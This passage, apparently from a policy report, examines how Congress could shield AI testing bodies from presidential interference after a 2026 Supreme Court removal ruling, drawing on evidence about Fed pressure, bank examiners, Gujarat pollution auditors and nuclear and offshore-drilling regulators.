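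The majority also held that the protection was constitutional, although the government hadn't challenged it. The First Congress created a national bank whose directors answered only to private stockholders, and Roberts, who also wrote this opinion, reasoned that the Federal Reserve continues that tradition. NPR's *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government's regulatory structure* (2026) quotes his remark that "ruinous financial panics" followed when the country abandoned an independent bank.

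An AI regulator would have trouble claiming the same exception. The economic argument for protecting central bankers partly applies to AI officials, but Roberts relied on the Federal Reserve's historical predecessors, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that the Court may look for a founding-era equivalent for other agencies. The closest equivalent for a testing body may be the Mint Board of 1792, which oversaw tests of new coins. Roberts concluded in *Slaughter* that the president could remove its members from that work. Only Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases, so a protected AI regulator would probably need both their votes and those of the three *Slaughter* dissenters.

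Congress could instead put AI oversight inside the Federal Reserve, but this might endanger the Federal Reserve's own protection. The law firm Jones Day (2026) noted that it is still unclear how much executive power the Federal Reserve may exercise while its governors have this protection. Licensing AI models has nothing to do with monetary policy, so it would invite a new challenge.

### Protecting people who only measure

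Congress has more room to protect a body that measures risks without deciding what to do about them. Roberts wrote that Congress may establish independent agencies to assist it with its own functions, and he cited a 1976 decision under which powers "of an investigative and informative nature" may count as such assistance. Congress might therefore be able to protect the head of a body that tests models and reports the results to Congress and the public. A different official, whom the president could dismiss, would decide whether to restrict a model. This would roughly match the division between testers and politicians described in the theory section.

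No court has approved such a body for AI, and the more power it had, the harder it would be to defend. Voluntary testing would probably be easiest to defend. If the testers could force a developer to hand over a model, judges might see them as enforcing the law, since Roberts described investigative powers, like prosecution, as executive. Sotomayor feared that even the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters, would lose its independence. Congress may have to choose between protecting the testers' leaders and letting the testers demand access.

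### What Congress can still write into law

Congress can also limit the decision instead of protecting the person who makes it. Suppose a statute allows an agency to block a model only if the model completes at least half of a published set of simulated attacks. The president can dismiss the official who applies this rule, but her replacement must apply the same rule, and a developer whose model is blocked after completing only a fifth of the attacks can go to court. Precise criteria are probably the strongest remaining protection against persecution. But tests soon become outdated, so Congress will be tempted to add a phrase such as "or otherwise poses a severe risk", which would give the official her discretion back.

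Two Supreme Court decisions from 2024 make the wording of a statute more important. Under *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, judges now decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means instead of accepting an agency's reasonable interpretation. Courts will therefore defer less to an official who stretches "severe risk" to cover a critic's model, or to cover a real danger that Congress didn't foresee. In *SEC v. Jarkesy*, the Court held that the securities regulator couldn't use in-house judges to impose fines for fraud, because the defendant had a right to a jury. An AI agency that wanted to fine a developer for lying about test results would probably have to go to court too. *Jarkesy* may not stop an agency from refusing a license, though, and that could cost the developer far more than a fine.

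Procedural duties are also on fairly firm legal ground. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules about how agencies do their work. So Congress could require an AI agency to:

- **Give written reasons.** A court can then check them. In 2019 the justices rejected the Commerce Department's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because it seemed contrived. Judges seldom go that far, however, and a careful official will think of a better explanation.
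- **Publish its results.** Outsiders can then check the decision against the test, though officials might use the need to keep details from attackers as an excuse to withhold embarrassing results.
- **Decide by a deadline.** This stops officials from punishing a developer through endless delay. But if the developer can release the model automatically once the deadline passes, an official can help a friend by doing nothing.

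Judges can enforce these duties, but mostly for companies that an agency has harmed, such as a developer whose model it blocked. If an agency approves a dangerous model made by an official's friend, other people will often struggle to show the concrete injury that federal courts require. Judges also give the executive broad discretion over whom to pursue, as Roberts repeated in *Slaughter*. Even a developer with a good case may not get a final judgment until its model is no longer at the frontier.

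Congress could still create a commission with members from both parties, even though the president could dismiss them. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum or a supermajority before such a commission can act. If the commission had three members from one party and two from the other, and needed four votes to act, the majority would have to persuade at least one member of the other party. If the president dismissed both minority members, the remaining three couldn't act. How much this would deter him depends on what the law lets developers do when the commission can't act. If every model needs a license, the dismissals would block approval of all new models, including those of his allies. If developers may release models unless the commission objects, the dismissals would free the whole industry from the commission's oversight.

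Staff below the leadership have some protection, but it is weakening. Civil-service law generally protects career employees from arbitrary dismissal but makes an exception for confidential and policy-making jobs. Gorsuch pointed out that in 2026 the government extended this exception to tens of thousands more positions. Jones Day thinks lawyers could also use *Slaughter* to argue that the president can dismiss civil servants. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the decision could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. An engineer who runs tests may have a good argument that she doesn't make policy, but that argument is weaker for the manager who chooses which dangers to test for.

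Congress also controls the budget, so it can fund testing generously or forbid an agency to spend money on a particular activity. In 2024 the Court upheld the funding of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which receives money through the Federal Reserve without a yearly vote in Congress. Congress could probably fund an AI agency the same way. Steady funding would help the agency hire its own experts, but it wouldn't stop the president from firing the agency's head.

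Inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside agencies, are a weaker safeguard. They can expose a favor but can't reverse it. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons before removing one. Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025 without doing so. A judge later found that he had broken the law but declined to reinstate them.

Congress could also use private auditors. Wilf-Townsend thinks *Slaughter* has made this approach more attractive, because a president can't simply dismiss them. But under a constitutional rule called the private nondelegation doctrine, a private organization may help carry out a law only if a government agency supervises it and keeps the final say. In 2025 the Supreme Court allowed a private nonprofit to help run a telephone subsidy program because the Federal Communications Commission kept control of the decisions.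 Private auditors could therefore test models and recommend what to do, but their findings could bind developers only if an official whom the president can dismiss had the power to overrule them. Wilf-Townsend sees signs that the Court may make this limit stricter.

### How much protection the ruling removed

Wilf-Townsend believes *Slaughter* removed an important safeguard just as events in 2026 were showing the dangers of direct political control. The FTC's membership supports his view. By the time of the ruling, it had two commissioners instead of five, and neither was a Democrat, so there was nobody from the other party to vote against a decision or tell the public what was wrong with it.

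Gorsuch gives reasons to think the safeguard was never very strong. He writes that Humphrey, the commissioner at the center of the leading case on independence, was a former congressman who seems to have owed his FTC job mainly to party loyalty, and perhaps also to close ties with lumber companies that the agency had investigated. Presidents also had other ways to influence commissions. In 2025, before the ruling, Trump extended White House review of new rules to many independent agencies. Sotomayor agrees that the FTC's priorities changed between administrations, but she takes this as evidence that commissioners were already accountable enough.

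The Securities and Exchange Commission's statute never expressly protected its commissioners from dismissal, yet presidents and courts generally treated them as protected. This suggests that their independence rested partly on custom, which a president can ignore without waiting for a court to rule.

Both readings could be right if for-cause protection did little to stop a president from changing an agency's general direction but kept him from dismissing someone over a single decision. AI oversight consists largely of single decisions about particular companies, so losing the protection may matter more for AI than for an agency that mainly writes general rules. This is a guess about how officials behave, and judges' opinions can't confirm it because they only establish which arrangements are lawful. Finding out how many commissioners changed a vote for fear of dismissal, or used their security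 to help an industry, requires comparing regulators who had this protection with regulators who didn't.

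## Measurements from other fields: independence, discretion and who pays the inspector

Economists can't rerun a country's history with and without an independent regulator, so they look for situations that approximate that comparison. They have compared countries whose central banks have different levels of legal protection, counted how often presidents met the head of the Federal Reserve, and followed American banks as two sets of examiners took turns inspecting them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, they worked with the pollution regulator to change the rules for a randomly chosen group of factories.

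### Presidents and interest rates

In the best-known comparison of central banks, published in 1993, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers used scores based on researchers' judgments of each bank's independence. They found that industrial countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation. Critics later objected that the laws protecting the banks may not be the cause. Voters who hate inflation, perhaps because their grandparents lost their savings to it, will elect politicians who avoid it and have little reason to object to an independent central bank. Independence and low inflation would then go together even if independence had no effect, and a government that copied the laws without having such voters might gain little. A comparison of AI regulators would have the same problem, since a public that worries about AI will probably demand both strict tests and well-protected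 testers.

Drechsel (2026), in *Political Pressure on the Fed*, avoided this problem by following one central bank over time. He went through the daily schedules of US presidents from 1933 to 2016 and found more than 800 meetings, calls and other contacts with Federal Reserve officials, 92 percent of them with the chair. Richard Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had six. These counts don't measure pressure directly, because a president may just want advice during a recession. Drechsel therefore needed an episode in which the contacts were almost certainly due to pressure, and he chose late 1971.

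Nixon blamed his 1960 defeat partly on a weak economy and tight money, and didn't want to repeat that in 1972. The Fed chair, Arthur Burns, was a friend who had advised him in the White House. The two met 17 times in each of the last two quarters of 1971, compared with a quarterly average of three over the whole period. Burns wrote in his diary that "the President will do anything to be reelected", and mentioned a stern letter urging him to expand the money supply. The Fed's interest-rate committee seems to have thought policy was too loose. Before the election, 20 of its 22 dissenting votes favored tighter policy, while 12 of the 17 after it favored easier policy.

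Drechsel then built a statistical model that predicts six quarterly series, including contacts, interest rates, prices and output, from their values over the previous eight quarters. Any errors in the predictions must come from new disturbances. He defined political pressure as a disturbance that raises the number of contacts, lowers interest rates and at first raises prices. He also required it to explain most of the unexpected jump in contacts in late 1971. He could then estimate when similar disturbances occurred under other presidents and what followed them.

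Ten extra contacts in a quarter lowered interest rates by about one percentage point and left prices about 4 percent higher after several years. Pressing the Fed half as hard as Nixon did for six months amounts to 17 contacts, so Drechsel multiplied 4 percent by 1.7 to estimate a price increase of roughly 7 percent. His earlier version, *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024), estimated more than 8 percent. He found little sign that the pressure increased output or reduced unemployment, as a president would have wanted.

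This estimate depends heavily on 1971. When Drechsel dropped the requirement about that year, the effect on prices became unclear after the first few quarters. He assumed the initial rise in prices, so his finding is that the rise lasts. His main specification clearly shows higher prices only at some points in time, and only with intervals that have a 68 percent chance of containing the true value. The United States also stopped exchanging dollars for gold in 1971, which could have raised prices on its own. Drechsel tested this by modeling a general inflationary shock in that year without using the contacts, and found that its effect on prices soon faded. Adding Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s gave results similar to his main ones. But he acknowledges that the diary has no "smoking gun", and one historian argues that Burns blamed inflation on causes such as union power,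 so Burns may have kept money loose partly out of conviction.

If Burns did give in, he did so despite having, as a Fed governor, the same long term and protection from dismissal that Lisa Cook relied on in 2026. Nixon could appeal to friendship and party loyalty and keep asking, so he didn't need to threaten Burns's job. Meetings are only one way to apply pressure. The Fed chair's calendars show just nine contacts with Donald Trump in Trump's first term, but other economists have studied the pressure he put on the Fed through his tweets.

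Drechsel also found that political pressure raised people's expectations of inflation more than an ordinary cut in interest rates did, probably because newspapers reported on the pressure. This fits the theory of commitment, in which people act on what they expect officials to do later.

### Does the law make regulators independent?

The Burns case shows that a well-protected official can still give way, but a single case can't show how often this happens. In *Shall the law set them free?*, Hanretty and Koop (2012) looked at regulatory agencies across Western Europe. They pointed out that the usual argument for independent agencies assumes that legal protection makes an agency independent in practice, that this independence changes its decisions, and that those decisions produce better results. They tested only the first assumption.

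The European study needed separate measures of independence on paper and in practice. In a related paper, *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, the same researchers used data from 175 agencies around the world and treated formal independence as a hidden trait, inferred from many legal provisions together, much as a teacher infers ability from answers to many questions. Actual independence is harder to observe, so the European study used the appointment of agencies' chief executives as a stand-in. It found that legal protection predicts actual independence, but that the rule of law in a country matters too. *The independence of regulatory authorities* similarly concludes that statutes shape an agency's autonomy without fully determining it.

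Appointments are an imperfect measure of independence, because a minister can appoint an engineer with no party ties and then pressure her every week, while a party member may resist pressure once in office. The relationship may also not be causal, since governments may give the strongest protection to agencies they never intended to interfere with. Still, the result suggests that losing legal protection could change how agencies behave, which is a reason to take *Trump v. Slaughter* seriously. The European evidence also suggests that an AI statute would have less effect in a country where officials often ignore the law.

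### One bank, two examiners

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) measured officials' decisions more directly. Many American banks with a state charter have both a state and a federal supervisor, and the law requires the two to take turns inspecting the bank every 12 or 18 months, depending on its size and condition. Both apply the same rules and rate banks on the same scale, from 1 for the soundest to 5 for the weakest. Since the law fixes the timetable, a bank can't arrange to have the friendlier examiner in a bad year. If the two supervisors consistently rate the same bank differently, the difference must come mainly from the supervisors.

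The study covered banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly reversed those downgrades by upgrading banks more often. Banks also reported more bad loans and lower profits under federal supervisors, so tougher examiners apparently made them disclose problems they would otherwise have left unreported.

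The banks' later performance suggests that the state supervisors were too lenient, rather than the federal ones too strict. A bank was more likely to get into severe difficulty the more lenient its state supervisor had been compared with the federal one. Agarwal and colleagues also reported more bank failures in states with more lenient supervision.

In 2012, Agarwal and colleagues thought regulatory capture explained part of the difference. A year later, they found no support for explanations based on corruption, including the hope of a later job in banking. They attributed the leniency to state supervisors' greater concern for the local economy, and to differences in staff and money. A state examiner who goes easy on a bank because half the shops in town borrow from it isn't taking a bribe, and local voters may well approve, but the bank's problems can grow while she waits. A national official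 who regards AI developers as the country's best hope for economic growth is in a similar position.

State regulators objected to the study, and their professional association, CSBS (2012), sent the economists formal comments. American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* reported that the regulators disputed some of the data and complained that two of the four economists worked for the Federal Reserve, which supervises some of these banks. That complaint is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the numbers are wrong. American Banker also reported that, for state banks under the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another federal supervisor, 65 percent of downgrades were federal and 35 percent were state, which is also close to two to one.

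A more serious limitation is that federal and state supervisors differ in several ways, including their resources and their distance from local politics, so the study can't show how much of the federal supervisors' toughness comes from distance alone. Its method is still useful, because when two supervisors who answer to different politicians examine the same thing, a consistent gap between their findings is a warning sign, even before anyone knows which of them is right. The American and British AI institutes could provide such a comparison if both tested the same models and published their results.

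### Changing who pays the auditor

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat decided that government inspections weren't controlling industrial pollution, and ordered plants with high pollution potential to hire private auditors. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollution and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Under the court's safeguards, auditors need technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, an audit firm can't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who files inaccurate reports can lose the right to audit.

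But the plant still chose the auditor and paid for the audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although proper sampling and analysis would have cost a typical plant about 40,000. Some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and mostly gave them only a formal review.

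Working with the regulator, the economists took all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, and put about half of them under new rules. They chose these plants by lot in 2009 and ran the experiment for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover an honest audit and leave a modest profit.
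3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these checks but not when they would happen.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at plants under the old rules. The economists could then compare what auditors reported with what was coming out of the chimneys and drains. For airborne particles, auditors under the old rules reported that 93 percent of plants were within the legal limit, but the checks showed that 59 percent were over it. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, where they wouldn't attract attention. The table shows the share of particle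 readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit:

| | Auditors' reports | Independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new rules reduced such false reports by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once also reported more honestly where the new rules applied, so it is unlikely that the experiment simply attracted better auditors. The firms were already capable of honest work, but the old system gave them little reason to do it.

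About six months after the last audits, the economists measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, or about a fifth of the typical spread among readings. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, which accounted for most of the improvement, and air pollution showed no clear change. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose because the dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions.

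The regulator's penalties probably explain this. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases when its own inspectors found a reading less than one and a half times the limit, and in over 70 percent when the reading was more than ten times the limit. About a tenth of the plants had lost their water or electricity at least once in the year before the experiment. Honest audits therefore gave the worst polluters a strong reason to change, but gave plants slightly over the limit little reason to.

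The economists introduced the new rules as a package, so they can't say how much each rule contributed. They have some evidence on the accuracy bonus, because reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when it began. This evidence is weaker, though, because the bonus began at all of those plants at the same time. The estimated fall in pollution also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. When the economists capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank from 0.21 to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. About three in ten plants submitted no audit in a given year.

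The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues worry that the people making the checks could eventually collude with the auditors. The researchers raised the money for the central fund, so the experiment doesn't show whether a legislature would keep paying for one. They tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, though the benefit depends on uncertain estimates of the harm from pollution.

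### Choosing whom to inspect

Other results from Gujarat, by some of the same economists, seem to support leaving decisions to officials. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a test the regulator ran during the audit experiment. It doubled its own inspectors' visits to some plants but gave up the right to decide where the extra visits went.

According to the research network J-PAL, every plant in the program was due one visit in the first quarter of the year, then had a 66 percent chance of another in each of the next three quarters, or about three planned visits a year. An engineer and a scientist carried out each inspection together. These rules made it hard for an official to protect a friend's plant or harass an opponent's, but plants became only slightly more compliant despite the additional visits.

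Duflo and colleagues suspected that the random visits were going to the wrong plants. They found that when inspectors chose which plants to visit, half the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. The economists then used the experiment to model how the regulator and the plants behave, and simulated different ways of assigning visits. In the simulations, inspections that the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

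That factor of three comes from a simulation, so it depends on the model being roughly right about how plants respond. Inspectors seem to have known enough to do much better than chance, but the economists found that the regulator knew rather little about how much each plant was polluting, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

### Can a regulator have both?

The audit experiment, in which plants lost the power to choose their auditor, suggests taking choices away from people who might abuse them. The inspection experiment, in which the regulator lost some of its power to choose which plants to visit, suggests that this can make inspection much less effective. Because these are different choices, a government could let its inspectors decide where to look while using a lottery to decide which inspector goes. It could also have someone else repeat a sample of the measurements.

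This would protect against some kinds of pressure. An inspector whose fee doesn't depend on the result has less reason to please the plant, and a random check might expose her if she takes a bribe. Duflo and colleagues note that fixed pay also stops an auditor from demanding more money to withhold a bad report, so it protects plants as well as the public. But if a minister tells the inspectorate to visit an opponent's factory every week, the opponent loses time and money even if every reading is honest, and inspectors who visit that often will probably find some violation.

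We can use the factor of three to estimate how much political interference would cancel out the benefit of discretion. Suppose a random visit reduces pollution by one unit and a visit the regulator chooses reduces it by three. If politics diverted half of the chosen visits to plants where they achieved nothing, the average would fall to 1.5 units, which is still more than random visits achieve. Discretion would lose its advantage once two-thirds of the visits were diverted.

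That is a surprisingly strong case for discretion, but it counts only pollution, not the harm to people the regulator harasses or the chance that they will stop criticizing the government. It also assumes that the remaining visits are as well targeted as before. If the minister's friends own the plants that inspectors most need to visit, protecting those friends removes the most valuable visits. In an industry with hundreds of plants, one friend is unlikely to account for two-thirds of the possible improvement, but with five frontier AI developers, one company might have by far the most dangerous model, and exempting it could make testing the others nearly pointless.

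A regulator can limit this risk by setting a minimum number of inspections for everyone and letting inspectors add more where they suspect a problem. Officials' friends then can't escape inspection completely, but their opponents would still need some protection against endless extra visits, such as a rule that inspectors record their reason before each one.

### What carries over to AI

Of these results, the one on auditors' pay probably carries over best to AI, because it depends on incentives that AI auditors would also have. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the company being audited hires the auditor directly. The companies that signed the White House accord in 2026 have also agreed to hire their own auditors. An AI auditor who needs repeat business has much the same reason to be lenient as an auditor in Surat had, and perhaps a stronger one, since losing one of five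 possible clients would hurt more. But Duflo and colleagues think that auditors in a concentrated market may have more reason to protect their reputations. They add that recent American history shows this isn't enough without supervision.

Finding enough auditors would be harder. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the first year, more firms wanted to join than the program could take, and engineering colleges could check their work. Few people outside the AI companies can test a frontier model well, so a lottery might keep picking auditors who used to work for the developer or its main rival.

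Disagreements between repeated measurements are also harder to interpret for AI. In Gujarat, a second team used the same instruments and procedures at the same outlet, so a large and consistent gap suggested that the auditor was cheating or careless. Retesting an AI model is in some ways easier than resampling smoke, but the result depends on how skillfully the testers draw out what the model can do. If one team gets a model to complete a simulated attack and another doesn't, the team that failed may be dishonest or just less skilled. An accuracy bonus like Gujarat's could then reward auditors for copying the checkers' methods, including their blind spots.

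AI also lacks the agreed standards that these fields had. Gujarat had a legal limit of 150 milligrams of particles per cubic meter, and a supervisor's judgment of a bank can be checked against whether the bank later gets into trouble. Without a limit like Gujarat's, an AI auditor can help a client by reporting a result accurately and calling it acceptable, with no need to falsify it.

The small number of developers makes experiments almost useless. Suppose a government randomly put two of the five major American developers under new audit rules and left three under the old ones. There are only ten ways to choose the two, so even if the new rules had no effect, both companies under them would behave better than the other three one time in ten. The government could instead randomize across individual tests or auditors, which would provide more observations but less information about how companies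 respond.

On the other hand, having so few developers removes part of the conflict between the Gujarat experiments' findings. A regulator with 20,000 plants has to choose which ones to visit, but an AI institute with enough staff could run the same basic tests on every new frontier model. It would then mostly use its discretion to decide which dangers to look for and how long to search. Those decisions are less visible than a list of inspections, so they may be easier to distort without anyone noticing.

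Better information also helps only if someone is willing to act on it. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat cleaned up because the regulator could cut off their electricity and often did. The American testing center has no such power, so a more honest report from it could have an effect only if other officials, customers or the press acted on it. Publication may put pressure on regulators as well as on the companies they regulate. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* (2018) describes a pilot in neighboring Maharashtra, where the regulator gave plants public star ratings. Early results suggested that a plant with a public rating was more likely to receive a formal notice that could lead to legal action.

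Nearly all of these studies measure leniency by central banks, bank examiners or pollution auditors. Drechsel defined political pressure as pressure to cut interest rates, because presidents rarely ask for higher ones. None of the studies measures how often officials use inspections to punish political opponents, or how well random assignment prevents it. The case for protecting AI developers from such abuse therefore has to rely on theory, law and the record of particular governments.

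## Official inquiries into agencies that both promoted and policed an industry

Statistical studies can show that one examiner is more lenient than another, but seldom why. Investigators who can question an agency's staff and read its files are more likely to find out. Much of their evidence concerns agencies charged with both promoting and policing an industry. Governments in the United States and Japan broke up or replaced three such agencies after critics or investigators concluded that promotion had interfered with policing. The earliest of these reforms led to the current American nuclear regulator, which is now under pressure to help the industry again.

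### The Atomic Energy Commission

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a single American agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), made nuclear weapons, developed civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety, according to *Governing Legislation*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC later took over the safety work. The AEC's regulators tried to protect the public without holding back a new industry, which the NRC's history calls a difficult goal. A stricter rule on plant sites, for example, might have discouraged companies from ordering the reactors the AEC wanted them to build. During the 1960s, a growing number of critics charged that the AEC's rules were too weak on radiation, reactor safety, plant sites and the environment.

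By 1974, criticism of the Atomic Energy Commission was so strong that Congress abolished it without waiting for a disaster. Both supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should handle promotion and regulation. The supporters probably saw that a safety approval from a reactor's promoter would do little to reassure worried neighbors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation in January 1975. Promotion went to a new research agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, as Wellock and Boyle (2025) recount in their official history of the split.

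Of the three cases, this one is the weakest evidence of how a dual role affects regulation, because it rests mainly on critics' charges and Congress's conclusions. Rules for a new technology might have been weak under any regulator. The split also didn't solve everything, since a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down under the new regulator in 1979. *Trump has undermined the agency* (Nilsen, 2026) reports that the accident had only very minor health effects but led to further reforms, including an enforcement office within the agency. The country has had no serious nuclear incident since. ProPublica's *DOGE goes nuclear* reports that many experts credit this to rigorous regulation and an intense safety culture.

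### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and policed drilling safety. James Watt, President Ronald Reagan's interior secretary, created it in 1982, when the government wanted to produce more energy at home. In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*, the director of the watchdog group POGO told Congress that the previous agency had neglected royalties because they were a minor part of its work. She complained that royalties and inspections were similarly lost among the new agency's other duties.

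Lease sales brought in money that officials could count, while inspections brought in none and delayed royalties if they stopped a company from drilling. This is the problem of competing tasks from the theory section, where one of the tasks is raising the government's own income. Meanwhile, companies were drilling in deeper water and more complicated rock. Grossman (2011) quotes a presidential commission's finding that these greater risks "were not matched by greater, more sophisticated oversight".

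The government set up that commission after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of April 2010, when a BP well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico and killed eleven workers. According to Rusch, in *Deepwater Horizon Commission Issues Report*, the commission blamed the blowout itself on identifiable mistakes by BP and two contractors, Halliburton and Transocean. But Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* quotes its finding that MMS also had a "built-in incentive" to promote drilling. ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions* reported that Bob Graham, the commission's co-chair, said the conflict "consistently led to revenue trumping safety" and that the regulators lacked expertise and were "consistently outmatched".

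Graham's two complaints need different remedies. Relieving safety inspectors of responsibility for collecting revenue removes a reason to be lenient, but inspectors who don't understand deepwater wells still won't notice problems with them.

The government broke up MMS one month after the spill began, before the commission could report. Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* links that decision to public and political attitudes. Graham and his co-chair, William Reilly, thought the separation didn't go far enough, because the new divisions all still reported to the same undersecretary. In 2011 the department put leasing and safety in separate bureaus. It is hard to judge how much this helped, because blowouts on that scale are rare and the oil companies had their own reasons to be more careful after 2010.

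### Japan's nuclear safety agency

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. The ministry promoted nuclear power, and its energy policy depended on keeping the reactors running. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The evacuation displaced 160,000 residents at its peak.

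The Diet, Japan's parliament, appointed an independent commission of ten people to investigate the Fukushima nuclear accident, including a seismologist, two doctors, two lawyers and a journalist. The Japan Times' *Japan's man-made nuclear fiasco* (2012) reports that they held 900 hours of hearings and interviewed 1,167 people in six months, and that the public could attend their meetings. They concluded that the accident was "manmade" and resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the plant's operator. Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports that they described the relationship between the safety agency and TEPCO as regulatory capture.

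The regulators and TEPCO had several chances to act, but "deliberately postponed decisions" or made ones that suited themselves, according to Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012). Postponement makes it easy for a regulator to put promotion ahead of safety, because nobody has to approve anything dangerous. Suppose an engineer warns that a tsunami could be higher than the plant's defenses. Ordering a higher wall would cost the company money and suggest that a running reactor isn't safe, so the regulator keeps asking for another study, and the wall is never built even though each request looks reasonable.

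The commission explained the failures less clearly than it described them. According to beSpacific's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, it attributed them to the organizational and regulatory systems, not to the competence of individuals. But World Nuclear News' *Fukushima a disaster 'Made in Japan'* reports that it also blamed Japanese culture itself. Moving the agency out of the ministry could fix the problem if the agency's place there was the cause, but if the cause was a wider habit of deference, the same people might behave the same way after the move.

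In September 2012 Japan replaced the agency with a Nuclear Regulation Authority outside the economy ministry. In 2024 the new authority refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, because it couldn't rule out an active fault underneath. This one refusal shows that the authority is willing to turn down a power company, but not whether it would act on a warning about a plant that is already running.

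### Why inquiries can mislead

The Deepwater Horizon and Fukushima inquiries are good evidence that a dual mandate can weaken oversight, and they show some of the ways it does so. But they don't show how often this happens, because governments rarely investigate an agency this thoroughly unless its industry has had a disaster. Some agencies may have done both jobs well for decades without being investigated. Suppose 100 agencies have a dual mandate, 100 others only police, and five in each group fail to prevent a disaster. Investigators would find a conflict of interest in all five failures in the first group and would probably blame it, even though splitting those agencies would not have prevented any of the disasters.

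Investigators also judge decisions after learning the outcome. A regulator who asked for another study in 2008 looks reckless after a tsunami, but she may have delayed a dozen other decisions without causing harm. Different investigators can also draw different conclusions from the same accident. The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026), a ten-year follow-up, notes that many bodies examined Fukushima, each from its own perspective and with its own proposals.

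These limits matter for CAISI, the American AI testing center, which also combines testing with promotion. The inquiries give good reason to worry about that combination, but no way to estimate how much harm it does. They also provide little evidence about the opposite mistake, wrongly blocking a useful technology, because that mistake causes no accident to investigate.

### The case that the NRC became too cautious

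The Trump administration accuses the NRC of the opposite mistake, being too cautious. *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), which the president signed on May 23, sets out his reasons. Between 1954 and 1978, the country authorized 133 reactors that companies later completed. Since then, the NRC has authorized far fewer, and only two of those have entered commercial operation. Trump argued that the agency tried to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" without regard for the cost, and that other energy sources also carry risks, such as air pollution. He also objected that the NRC charges applicants by the hour, so a slow review brings in more fees.

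The argument about other risks is a good one. People will blame an official for licensing a reactor that leaks, but if she refuses the license and a coal plant runs for another 20 years, few of the people made ill by its smoke will blame her. An agency that only polices an industry may therefore lean toward refusing licenses, just as one that also promotes the industry may lean toward approving them. Congress had already responded to this concern when it told the NRC, in the bipartisan ADVANCE Act of 2024, to regulate efficiently and not to limit the benefits of nuclear energy unnecessarily.

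The reactor count is less convincing. Trump's own figures suggest that companies received permission for some reactors and never finished them, which regulation alone can't explain. ProPublica reports that some experts blame the cost of financing multibillion-dollar plants. In 2007 the NRC was expecting at least 20 applications for 29 reactors. It grew to about 4,000 employees by 2010 but took nearly four years to license two reactors in Georgia, and most of the other applications came to nothing, according to Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), which favors the reforms. The reviews were slow, but faster ones might not have produced many more reactors.

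### Pressure on a separate regulator

Trump's order partly restored the dual mandate. He told the NRC that its mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety", and that it should weigh economic and national security benefits alongside safety. The NRC had to decide on any new reactor within 18 months. The order also capped the fees it could collect, so a long review would now cost the agency money instead of earning it. He also ordered staff cuts and gave the agency 18 months to finish rewriting its regulations. The NRC can still refuse an application, but its staff have less time to find grounds to do so.

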